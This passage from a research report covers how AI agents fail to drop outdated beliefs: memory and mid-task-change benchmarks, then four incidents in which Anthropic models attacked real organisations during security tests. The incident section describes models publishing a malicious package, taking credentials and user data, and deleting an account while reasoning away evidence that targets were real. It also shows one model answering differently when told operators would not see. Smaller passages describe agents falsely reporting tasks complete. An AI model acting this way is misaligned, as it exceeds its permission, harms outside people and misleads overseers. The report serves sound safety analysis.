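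Many of LightMem's errors began when it stored the new remark. Its search for related entries found the old one 60.5 per cent of the time, but it marked only 3.3 per cent of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store. In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system said so when asked directly, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

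GPT-4o-mini, the model that read these entries, is weak by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might have noticed the conflict. But the model's weakness can't fully explain the result, because CUPMem, a prototype that resolves such conflicts when it writes to memory, scored 68.0 per cent overall with the same model.

### Higher scores in a different setting

The newest models in the original STALE test date from March 2026, so 55.2 per cent is not the limit for current models. In September, *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher scores for Gemini 3 Flash, but only on the 200 knock-on scenarios, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46.0 per cent.

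| Knock-on scenarios | Valid? | Premise | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history (Chao and colleagues) | 69.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, empty memory (Xiong and colleagues) | 0.5 | 5.5 | 20.5 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain retrieval (Xiong and colleagues) | 67.8 | 66.8 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with TRACE (Xiong and colleagues) | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 88.8 |

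TRACE is a layer that checks which memories still hold before an agent uses them. Even without it, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two tests differed in several ways. In the newer one, an agent leaves partway through the history, four others handle the remaining conversations, and the first returns to answer. That agent reads a limited number of retrieved items, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro read the whole history. The newer test also used a different grading model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

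The scores on the validity question are almost the same, at 69.0 and 67.8 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the premise question, where the score rose from 14.0 to 66.8 per cent. Part of that rise may come from the set-up or the marking. On a subset of 60 cases, Qwen3.5-122B passed 26.7 per cent of the premise questions with plain retrieval, whereas the smaller Qwen3.5-27B had passed 3.5 per cent in the original test. Even in the new setting, STALE is not easy for every model. Over the three questions, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 28.3 per cent with plain retrieval and 52.3 per cent with TRACE, while DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 22.1 and 54.4 per cent.

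In the empty-memory row, the agent still passed a fifth of the behaviour questions, presumably because sensible general advice sometimes suits the user's new situation. Anyone who runs STALE should include this baseline, since an agent that scores 20 per cent on behaviour may not be using its memory.

### A defeater that the agent has to look for

In STALE the defeater is somewhere in the conversation history. Often it sits in a separate record that the agent would have to open, and an agent with hundreds of notes can't check them all. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested which notes agents choose to check. The agent inherits six one-line memories, each linked to the record behind it, and may open two of those records before it decides what a business should do. The main scenario runs as follows:

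- **Day 31.** A record reports that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and forbids using it again. One of the six memories states this.
- **Day 68.** A newer record corrects the measurement and withdraws the ban. The memory stays as it was.
- **Day 76.** With business figures falling, the agent sees its six memories and five possible actions, and chooses two memories to check. If it picks the one about the discount, it will receive both the old record and the newer one.
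- **Day 79.** A competitor cuts its prices for a second time, which makes the discount tempting. The agent reads the records and decides.

Six Claude and GPT models each completed this version 25 times, and their decisions followed the outdated memory in 116 of the 150 runs (77.3 per cent). The rate was 74.7 per cent both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. The second scenario involved a ban on a cheap but unreliable vendor. Two later quarters of delivery data had made that ban out of date, whereas the discount ban had been wrong from the start.

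Nakayashiki then redirected one of the agent's two checks to the outdated memory. The table counts decisions that matched the current record.

| Run | Agent chose both checks | One check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Discount scenario | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Same, with new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Supplier scenario | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Supplier scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
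| Discount scenario, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The supplier scenario needed correcting because it gave the agent three days to act, but switching suppliers took six weeks. Several agents that had read the newer record cited the deadline as their reason for not switching.

These agents had little trouble retracting the ban once they saw the defeater. In the main run, those that chose to check the discount memory followed the current record 32 times out of 32, compared with 2 out of 118 for those that didn't. Redirecting the check made almost no difference when the ban was still in force, so the agents weren't treating every ban they checked as void.

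The agents went wrong in choosing which memories to check. Picking two memories at random would include the discount memory a third of the time, but across the main run the agents picked it only 20.1 per cent of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the memory's wording and left the rest of its evidence favourable, they picked it 66.9 per cent of the time. The agents apparently treat a memory that states a firm prohibition as settled. This may be reasonable if prohibitions rarely go out of date, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they do.

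The problem was worst when agents could make only a few checks. In a later experiment, agents allowed one check chose to check the discount memory 5.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 17.0 per cent with two checks, 41.7 per cent with three and 88.7 per cent with four. With four checks out of six, they did better than the 66.7 per cent expected by chance.

### A one-sentence rule

Redirecting a check by hand requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date, so it isn't a remedy. Nakayashiki therefore tried an instruction that doesn't identify the memory. It told agents to "prefer inherited memories that state a limit or prohibition" on one of the actions they were considering. In a version of the discount scenario where three of the six memories stated limits and one of those three was out of date, the instruction raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from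 16 of 150 to all 150.

A rule similar in form, to prefer the oldest memories, had no effect. Neither did showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory, even though Hu and Ramachandran found that larger models rely heavily on dates when two statements conflict. In this test, three of the six memories had newer records, and the dates didn't indicate which change mattered.

The perfect score overstates how precisely the rule identifies the outdated memory. Three memories stated limits, so an agent that followed the rule but chose among them at random would reach the outdated one two thirds of the time with two checks. With a single check, the rule raised the share of agents choosing the right memory from 0.3 to 43.7 per cent, modestly above the one third expected from a random choice among the three. The outdated limit also applied to the action that the situation made tempting.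 If it had concerned something less prominent, agents following the rule might have used both checks on limits that were still valid.

The results are also limited because Nakayashiki wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as current, and real stores hold far more than six memories. The test also covers only one kind of error, in which the agent obeys a ban that no longer applies and misses an opportunity. An agent that deletes a table because of an old note about backups makes the opposite error, relying on an outdated permission. The agents were much more willing to check the discount memory when it contained no ban, so they might check the backup note more often too, but this needs to be tested.

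The rule is still easy to try on another agent. A tester could plant a few outdated notes, some permitting an action and some forbidding one, and compare the agent's checks with and without the rule.

### Correct memories that agents don't act on

Retrieving the right version of a changed fact doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user might agree to a refund in one session and change the amount in the next. In a third session, the agent has to issue the refund and can find the amount only in its memory. The score depends on what the agent does with its tools.

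With GPT-4.1 mini and ordinary retrieval by similarity, the latest value was in the model's input in 55 cases. The agent acted on it in 30, so it failed to use a correct memory 45 per cent of the time. This figure is an upper bound because the program that searched the tool calls for each value missed some that the agent did use, often because the agent had reformatted them. A person checked 100 cases and disagreed with the program on seven, all of which were misses of this kind.

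"Ignored" also covers several kinds of behaviour. The retrieved text often contained both the old and new values, with no date to show which was newer. Some agents chose the old value, some averaged the two, and some asked the user. Asking may be the best response to an undated conflict, even though it fails the task.

With this kind of retrieval, agents across three models and three domains completed 30 to 95 per cent of the tasks that depended on a changed fact. With a summary that a language model rewrote after each session, they completed 80 to 100 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 also did better with the summary in the one domain where Mishra and Mishra tested it, completing 100 per cent of the tasks, compared with 75 per cent with retrieval.

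Even with the complete transcript of earlier sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75 per cent, while the three main models scored 100. It quoted the updated refund amount correctly but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had told it. That is arguably the right decision for a company's refund system. A tester should therefore also run each model with the complete transcript, and read the failures before attributing them to its memory.

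### Scoring systems that rewrite their records

Testers often score the memory system alone, by checking whether the top search result is the current version of a fact, but this can be very misleading. In Murshed's experiments with 892 facts from Wikidata, two set-ups returned the same top result for all 468 test questions, though one had deleted the old versions and the other had kept them lower in the list. When Qwen2.5-14B answered from the top five results, it was right 98.3 per cent of the time with the old versions deleted and 32.7 per cent with them kept. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9 and 68.4 per cent.

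Showing the year beside each result almost removed the difference for both models. Here the models only needed to know which version was newer, and they could tell that from the dates. In Nakayashiki's test, the agent had to decide which record was worth opening, and dates helped little with that.

Scoring gets harder when a system rewrites its entries. A tester usually tracks each entry by an ID that links it to the statement it came from, and gives credit if the top entry has the current statement's ID. Murshed compared this method with reading the entry's text, and with Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy when it answered from the system's top five entries. The table covers 150 facts.

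| System | Current by ID | Current by text | Model's answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | 91.3% | 57.3% | 72.0% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 80.0% | 14.7% | 61.3% |
| ERASE with Qwen2.5-14B | 85.3% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

Scoring by ID gave the older version of Mem0 a score that was 34 points too high. When that version updated an entry, it could attach the new statement's ID but leave the old text in place, so an entry labelled as current still gave the cyclist's former team. In the newer version, 62 per cent of entries carried an ID that belonged to a different person or organisation, and the ID score was too low.

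Checking the stored text directly can reject accurate entries. LangMem, for example, merged successive versions into short histories, such as "rode for one team, then for another". These fail a check that allows only the current value. The model's answers are a better guide to what an agent would do, though they depend on which model reads the entries.

ERASE, which Murshed rebuilt from its published description, edits or deletes stored facts when a new one arrives. Checking IDs, text or answers gives nearly the same result for ERASE. However, with Qwen2.5-14B it also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement never mentioned. For 13.3 per cent of the facts, the results it returned contained no version, old or new. A test that counts only outdated answers would miss these deletions, so it should also ask about facts that have not changed.

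## Testing agents when conditions change during a task

A conclusion can also go out of date during a task. Suppose the agent is clearing out forty old tables and copies each one to backup storage before deleting it. At the fifteenth table, the copy command returns "quota exceeded". The agent has to recognise, without being told, that this error is a defeater for its assumption about free storage. It then has to stop deleting and find somewhere else for the remaining copies.

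If the agent keeps deleting, it has failed to retract, and if it stops but can't find a safe way to finish, it has failed to replan. A test that scores only task completion gives both failures a zero, although only the first loses data.

### STT-Arena

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which a change partway through ruins the obvious plan. Each task has a small simulated system, such as a delivery network, that the agent reads and alters through tools. The system contains a trigger that takes effect when a certain condition becomes true. The trigger may alter the system's state or make a tool unavailable.

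In one design, the agent ships insulin to a clinic. Once a vehicle is on the road and the agent looks up the clinic's opening hours, the closing time changes from 17:00 to 12:00 and the end of the delivery window changes from 17:00 to 10:00. The agent is supposed to cancel the delivery and send a faster vehicle by a direct route. But the original request asks for delivery before 08:00, so a plan that met it would also meet the new deadline, and the task doesn't test retraction. Task designers can easily make this kind of mistake.

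Hui and colleagues screen their tasks with two checks. First, one agent writes a plan that assumes nothing will change, and a second agent runs it. They keep the task only if the trigger for the change fires and the plan fails. Three people then review the remaining tasks.

Short programs grade the 197 solvable tasks by comparing the final state of the system with a checklist of requirements. The other 30 tasks are impossible after the change, and a language model judges whether the agent recognised this and told the simulated user. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, averaged over three runs.

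| Model | Easy (71) | Medium (67) | Hard (59) | Impossible (30) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.1 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 30.0 | 17.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest, at 35.39 per cent, but it leads GPT-5.4 by only two tasks. Among the models given eight tries per task, even the best solved fewer than half. All these models date from before the summer of 2026, so current ones may do considerably better.

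The impossible tasks come closest to a pure test of retraction, because the agent has no new plan to find. However, an agent that called every task impossible would pass all 30. STT-Agent-4B, a small model that Hui and colleagues trained on tasks of this kind, passes 64.4 per cent of the impossible tasks but only about 21 per cent of the solvable ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are 52.2 and about 33 per cent. The small model may be better at recognising impossible tasks, or it may be quicker to call any task impossible. A tester could distinguish the two by counting how often each model declares a solvable task impossible.

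Hui and colleagues also ran four models on versions of the tasks without triggers. All four did better when nothing changed, and they ranked differently, so an ordinary tool-use benchmark is a poor guide to how well an agent copes with change. A task with a trigger also requires more work, since the agent has to undo some steps and plan new ones, so the size of the drop doesn't measure failed retraction alone.

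### Three failures and one failed run

Hui and colleagues describe three recurrent failures: the agent keeps acting on the old state, misreads the cause of an error, or doesn't check whether its new plan meets the goal. The third occurs in a run where the agent has to deliver 500 doses of vaccine to a clinic by 15:00.

1. The agent finds 500 doses at Warehouse North, reserves them and dispatches a vehicle.
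2. The cold store at Warehouse North fails. The system quarantines the doses, releases the reservation and cancels the vehicle.
3. The agent notices the cancellation, finds 320 doses at Warehouse East and reserves them all.
4. It dispatches a second vehicle. The tool returns "success" with an arrival time of 14:35, and the agent reports that the task is complete.

The clinic is 180 doses short, and Warehouse South has 200 that the agent never looked for. The agent stopped relying on Warehouse North as soon as the cancellation appeared, so it did retract its earlier conclusion. Its mistake was to treat a successful dispatch as a completed order, and making it quicker to notice defeaters would not have helped.

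The example of a misread cause is closer to a failed retraction. An agent is booking a flight from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule bars the passenger from changing planes there without a visa. The booking tool reports that the passenger is ineligible for this routing. The agent retries with the passenger's number written in different ways, then checks that the flight still has seats and tries again. Finally, it switches to a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applies, because it still assumes that the passenger may change planes anywhere.

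Hui and colleagues illustrate acting on an old state with an agent that has to start watering a field at 07:00. The agent looks for an existing watering schedule, gets the reply "not found", and tries more than 20 other names for the schedule. Nothing changes during the part of the run they describe, and the schedule may never have existed. So the agent failed to retract an assumption that was probably wrong from the start, rather than failing to notice a change.

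Retrying once is often sensible because tools sometimes fail temporarily. One "not found" reply is weak evidence that no schedule exists, but twenty such replies to twenty guesses are much stronger evidence. A test should therefore state how many retries it allows and which error messages count as defeaters the first time they appear, such as "passenger ineligible".

### Claims that survive contradicting tool output

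Diagnosing a fault in a cloud system requires retraction even if the system stays the same, because the result of any query can contradict an earlier guess. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the alerts from 300 faults in two such systems, in 48,000 runs. In some runs, the model alternated between reasoning and tool calls (ReAct). In others, it wrote a plan first or received all the information in one prompt. ReAct has no mechanism for revising earlier beliefs when new information arrives (*Think Locally, Explain Globally*, 2026), so the model has to make any retraction itself.

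Riddell and colleagues listed 16 reasoning failures and used GPT-5 to mark them in 3,073 runs. One is "failure to update belief", in which a model keeps a claim after a later tool result contradicts it. For example, a model guesses that the data store Redis is discarding entries to save memory. A query then shows that Redis is normal, but the model still blames Redis in its final diagnosis. The researchers distinguish this from anchoring, in which a model settles on one explanation early and never explores others.

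Runs averaged 5.1 failures of all kinds with ReAct, 4.8 with a plan and 4.6 with a single prompt. When the models used tools, procedural failures, a group that includes failure to update, were far more frequent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and two Qwen 3 models than in the larger models.

When a model failed to update, its chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 15 percentage points lower than in other runs, and less than 55 per cent as high. This is a correlation, and harder faults could cause both failures to update and wrong diagnoses. Some of the correlation may also come from the marking, because a final answer that contradicts the evidence is likely to be wrong.

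Failed retraction seems not to have been the main difficulty for the strongest model, Qwen 3 32B. On the simpler system, its three guesses included the right fault in the right place 36 per cent of the time with a single prompt and 35 per cent with ReAct. On the harder system, the figures were 7 and 9 per cent. If the model had trouble mainly with evidence that arrived after it had formed a view, it should have done much better with the single prompt.

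### A map that has changed

As in STALE, a model may recognise an outdated belief when asked about it and still act on it. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested recognition and action on the same maps. An agent has to cross a frozen lake of 64 squares, some of which are holes. Its memory holds one note per square, such as "safe at (2,5)", but some notes are outdated because holes have frozen over or safe squares have become holes. The agent also sees a correct, current map of the whole lake, which shows every defeater.

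In the first task, the model marks each note as valid or outdated. Sun and Zhang score this with F1, which combines the share of flagged notes that were outdated with the share of outdated notes that the model flagged. When the map was a text list, four of the six models averaged above 0.88 out of 1.

In the second task, the model has at most 50 moves to cross the lake. It has no notes, all 64 notes, or only those it kept after checking them against the map and removing any it judged outdated. The table gives results for three models, with 250 runs per condition, using a text map on which changes were clustered.

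| Model | Died, no notes | Died, all notes | Died, checked notes | Reached goal, no notes | Reached goal, all notes | Reached goal, checked notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% | 53.6% | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |

GPT-4o scored above 0.91 at spotting outdated notes on these maps, yet it walked into a hole in three quarters of the runs where it kept them all. It died after 8.5 moves on average, compared with 14.5 for successful crossings, which suggests that it followed the notes straight into the holes. In one run it followed a "safe" note onto a new hole and died on its ninth move. On the same map with checked notes, it went round the hole and reached the goal in 26 moves. The model could therefore recognise the defeaters when asked,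 but it didn't reliably use them when choosing its moves.

In the control runs without notes, GPT-4o had only a correct map but still died 28.0 per cent of the time, so most of the deaths with checked notes probably reflect poor navigation, not failed retraction. Labelling the outdated notes perfectly brought no detectable improvement either. The death rate was 46 points higher with all the notes than without notes, which is a better estimate of the harm from outdated beliefs. This estimate may be somewhat high, because GPT-4o without notes ran out of moves in 43 per cent of runs, and an agent that dithers encounters fewer holes.

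Some models failed at the earlier step of detecting the change. When the same maps were shown as pictures, F1 ranged from 0.887 for Qwen3.6-Plus to 0.067 for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5 per cent of the "safe" notes for squares that had become holes and 5.0 per cent of those for squares that were still safe, so its answers hardly depended on the picture. It still reported full confidence every time, and in some answers it described the picture as matching the note, so someone who read only its explanations would conclude that it had checked.

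### Longer tasks and successive versions

An undetected change does more damage in a long task because later steps build on the resulting error. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success fell slowly at first and then abruptly. The abrupt drop came after very few added subtasks on websites, and after considerably more on operating systems and databases.

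The failures fell into seven categories, three of which can involve a failed retraction. An agent may miss a change in its environment, for instance by issuing commands that depend on an earlier command the system refused. It may keep a false assumption, such as that every table has a column called "created_at". Or it may let an early error compound by treating a failed step as done.

Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5 per cent of failures to the course of the run and 27.5 per cent to the agent's design. That split doesn't isolate retraction, because missed changes and accumulated errors are in one category and false assumptions are in the other. They identify poor planning and forgetting earlier instructions as the main problems in long tasks. An agent that forgets the rule "never touch the payments data" has also stopped acting on something it once accepted, but without any defeater, so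 encouraging retraction could make this problem worse.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests changes between tasks rather than during them. In one series, an agent must always publish a web page on port 8080, but successive versions of the task change the deployment method, the file path, the permissions and the rules for code branches. Other series cover software projects and a user's preferences. Agents scored an average of 39.6 per cent across the three areas.

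EvoArena also measures how often an agent solves every version in a series. This figure would be low even if the changes between versions caused no difficulty. An agent that solved each version 80 per cent of the time, independently, would complete a series of five only 33 per cent of the time. Testing each version with and without the agent's memory of earlier ones would be more informative, since an agent without that memory has no earlier conclusions to retract.

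Xu, Li and their co-authors also point out the opposite error. An agent that overwrites an old rule may lose one that still applies to an older release, or that would apply again after a rollback. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) extends the idea to changes in the agent's own tools and skills, and in the specialist agents it can call on.

### Separating failed retraction from failed replanning

A tester can distinguish the two failures by running each task in three versions. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, conditions change partway through. In the third, a fresh agent takes over just after the change, with the same goal and partly finished work but none of the earlier conversation.

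| Nothing changes | Change partway | Fresh agent after the change | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The agent can't do this kind of task |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | It can't find a new plan |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | It missed the change or kept the old conclusion |

In the vaccine task, the fresh agent would start with the doses at Warehouse North already in quarantine. If it also sent 320 doses and stopped, the fault would be in its planning. The fresh agent must be able to query the current state, but it must not receive a summary that points out what changed, because that would make the third version easier for another reason. Each version also needs several runs.

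If the pattern suggests that the old conclusion is at fault, the tester can use the record of the run to narrow the fault down further. The tester marks the first tool result that revealed the change, then counts later actions that make sense only if the old conclusion still holds. In the storage example, deleting the sixteenth table without a copy counts, but listing other storage locations does not. If no tool result revealed the change, the agent had nothing to recognise, and the tester asks instead whether it should have checked for changes.

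The test also needs control cases, missing from STT-Arena, in which the change doesn't defeat the plan. For example, the agent should carry on when a timeout clears on the second try, when the price changes for something it isn't buying, or when the disk is full on a server it doesn't use.

STT-Arena and the frozen lake change conditions between the agent's steps, so the agent can see the change in the next tool result or map before it reasons much further. But a user may change a requirement when a model is several minutes into its reasoning and much of its work already depends on the old one. To test this, a tester can stop the model partway, add the new requirement and let it continue, then compare the result with a run that had the requirement from the beginning. Varying when the interruption happens would show whether a conclusion becomes harder to withdraw as more work depends on it.

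## Harm from acting on an assumption that no longer holds

Between January and July 2026, four of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Each model assumed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, despite having evidence to the contrary.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environments as simulations without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and no person took part in the conversation.

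The prompt's statement about internet access was false from the start rather than true at first and later outdated. When a model given such a prompt reaches something resembling the internet, either someone has built a fake internet for the exercise or the prompt is mistaken. If the prompt is mistaken, it no longer supports the conclusion that the systems are simulated, just as the green light stopped being evidence once the page turned out to be cached.

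### The four incidents

Anthropic later judged Claude Mythos 5's case the most worrying. The model found credentials that gave it access to the real internet, which it took for a simulation, and planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It noticed early on that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked real, and wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then abandoned that conclusion because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections, though they were genuine, and took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the systems were staged. The date was poor evidence, because people use models after their training data ends, so a model should expect to see later dates.

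The package stayed public for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a security company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, a fictional company, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company and its users were real, but assumed the organisers had included the company in the exercise, because the names nearly matched and it could reach the website from the exercise network. Nobody had given it permission to attack a real business. It attacked the company in four runs, taking credentials and user data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account.

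An unreleased research model's target machine shut down as scheduled after 24 hours. The model then tested whether the internet it could reach was real. It found genuine security certificates, but also oddities such as replies that seemed too fast, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets, got into one company's system and downloaded files. Much later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

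The fourth case happened in January but became known only through a September assessment by Anthropic. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It retracted its assumption that it could finish the task and tried to end it, but a fault in the testing software prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times, and kept looking for the flag in between. It mistook an outside organisation's machine for part of the exercise, gained full control of it and read one person's personal information. It considered at only one point in the run that the machines might belong to strangers.

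### The model that stopped

The research model was the only one to stop attacking because it judged the target to be real and unrelated to the exercise. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign because the model was also the newest of the three then known to be involved, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from three different exercises.

Later experiments suggest that the stop was lucky. Researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company's name and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in 5.5 per cent of the replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely.

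The company's name mattered, because the model never backed off when the researchers replaced it with an invented one. When they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it backed off every time, compared with 14 per cent of the time after a neutral opening. So this model seems to have backed off once it had firmly concluded that its target was real, but it rarely reached that conclusion unaided.

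### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment (a harness is the software that runs a test). There is a good case for this, since the prompts gave the models false information. Security exercises also often include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that a model has left the exercise. The models found an open connection and did not have to break out of anything. Axios corrected the first version of *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point. None of the models pursued any goal except the flag.

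An experiment from the September assessment supports part of this reading. When researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, so a working way to quit might have prevented at least two of the four incidents.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models, but still held that the test set-up had contributed. In September, Anthropic found two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even where this could do harm). It also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

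Part of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from the tool results that Mythos 5 received during its run. Researchers showed each result on its own to a fresh copy of the model, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified such a sign in about 1 per cent of its actions. Some of this gap is legitimate, because the fresh copies lacked the earlier context. That context included the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which was a reason to doubt any single clue.

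The prompt gave Mythos 5 reason to believe it was in a simulation, but not to discount hundreds of clues that it was on the real internet. Suppose the prompt justified 99 per cent confidence in a simulation, and each clue was three times as likely to appear on the real internet as on a fake one. Five independent clues would reduce that confidence to about 29 per cent. The actual clues were not fully independent, because one excellent replica would explain them all, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a replica.

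The agent's answers to questions also changed in a way that the evidence does not explain. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the agent acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so in about 15 per cent, although signs of the real internet had continued to appear. The rate also depended on who might read the answer, rising from 13 to 27 per cent when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see.

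The best evidence for recklessness comes from replays that began just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The researchers edited the previous output to include signs of a real system. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the edit. What the model wrote about its situation hardly affected what it did, much as GPT-4o could identify outdated notes about the frozen lake and still follow them into the holes.

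When the output included a blunter message that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2 per cent or less without any new evidence. Unjustified retractions like this were common. When the model had admitted some risk and had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time. Even the 5 per cent estimate did not justify going ahead, which would make sense only if harming a real organisation were less than 19 times as bad as leaving the exercise unsolved.

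The misconfiguration can't explain a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own security test. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The September reading therefore fits Mythos 5 better. The misconfiguration let it reach real systems, but the replays are strong evidence that it would have carried on even after acknowledging that the systems might be real. The July reading fits Opus 4.6 better, because that model repeatedly tried to stop. The research model falls between the two. It made a serious effort to find out where it was, but then interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. When researchers replayed its deliberation, it concluded 75 per cent of the time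 that it was in a simulation.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. In late November 2026, METR's online list of publications included no report on the four incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals with a different case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's August report, so it offers no independent check on the September findings.

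### Permission that does not cover the next step

Opus 4.7's mistake was to treat permission to attack one system as permission to attack another. It had already identified its target as real, so evidence that the target was real could not have corrected this mistake. An agent's assumption that it has permission is also a default assumption. It rests on what someone said or agreed to, and the agent should stop relying on it when that person withdraws permission or when the next step falls outside what they agreed to.

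Researchers replayed the run with different additions to find out what would make Opus 4.7 leave the company alone. The table gives the percentage of replays with each outcome.

| Addition to the run | Only read pages or user data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Left the company alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 | 31.3 |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
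| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8 | 2.1 | 77.1 |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The business record made almost no difference, as expected, since Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real. The banner prevented most of the attacks, and the operator's note prevented all of them. Opus 4.7 therefore responded well when shown a defeater about permission. Without one, ownership or authorisation came up in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

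When the researchers asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. They then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. These concessions don't by themselves show that asking about the source of permission is a good check, because the follow-up question was leading and models often give way to a challenge that contains no evidence. To rule out that explanation, a tester would have to ask the same question about a target that the model did have permission to attack, and see whether it defended its authorisation.

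An agent that receives a restriction partway through a task can also stop following it within a few steps. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, the researchers inserted a user message limiting the model to the systems named in its task.

| Model turns between the message and the decision | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No message | 0% |

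The intervening turns contained the model's own continued activity, so they also gave it an example of carrying on as before. This example may matter more than the distance, since models in other experiments strongly favoured their own earlier answers. Either way, telling a model once that permission is withdrawn may not be enough. Anthropic found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

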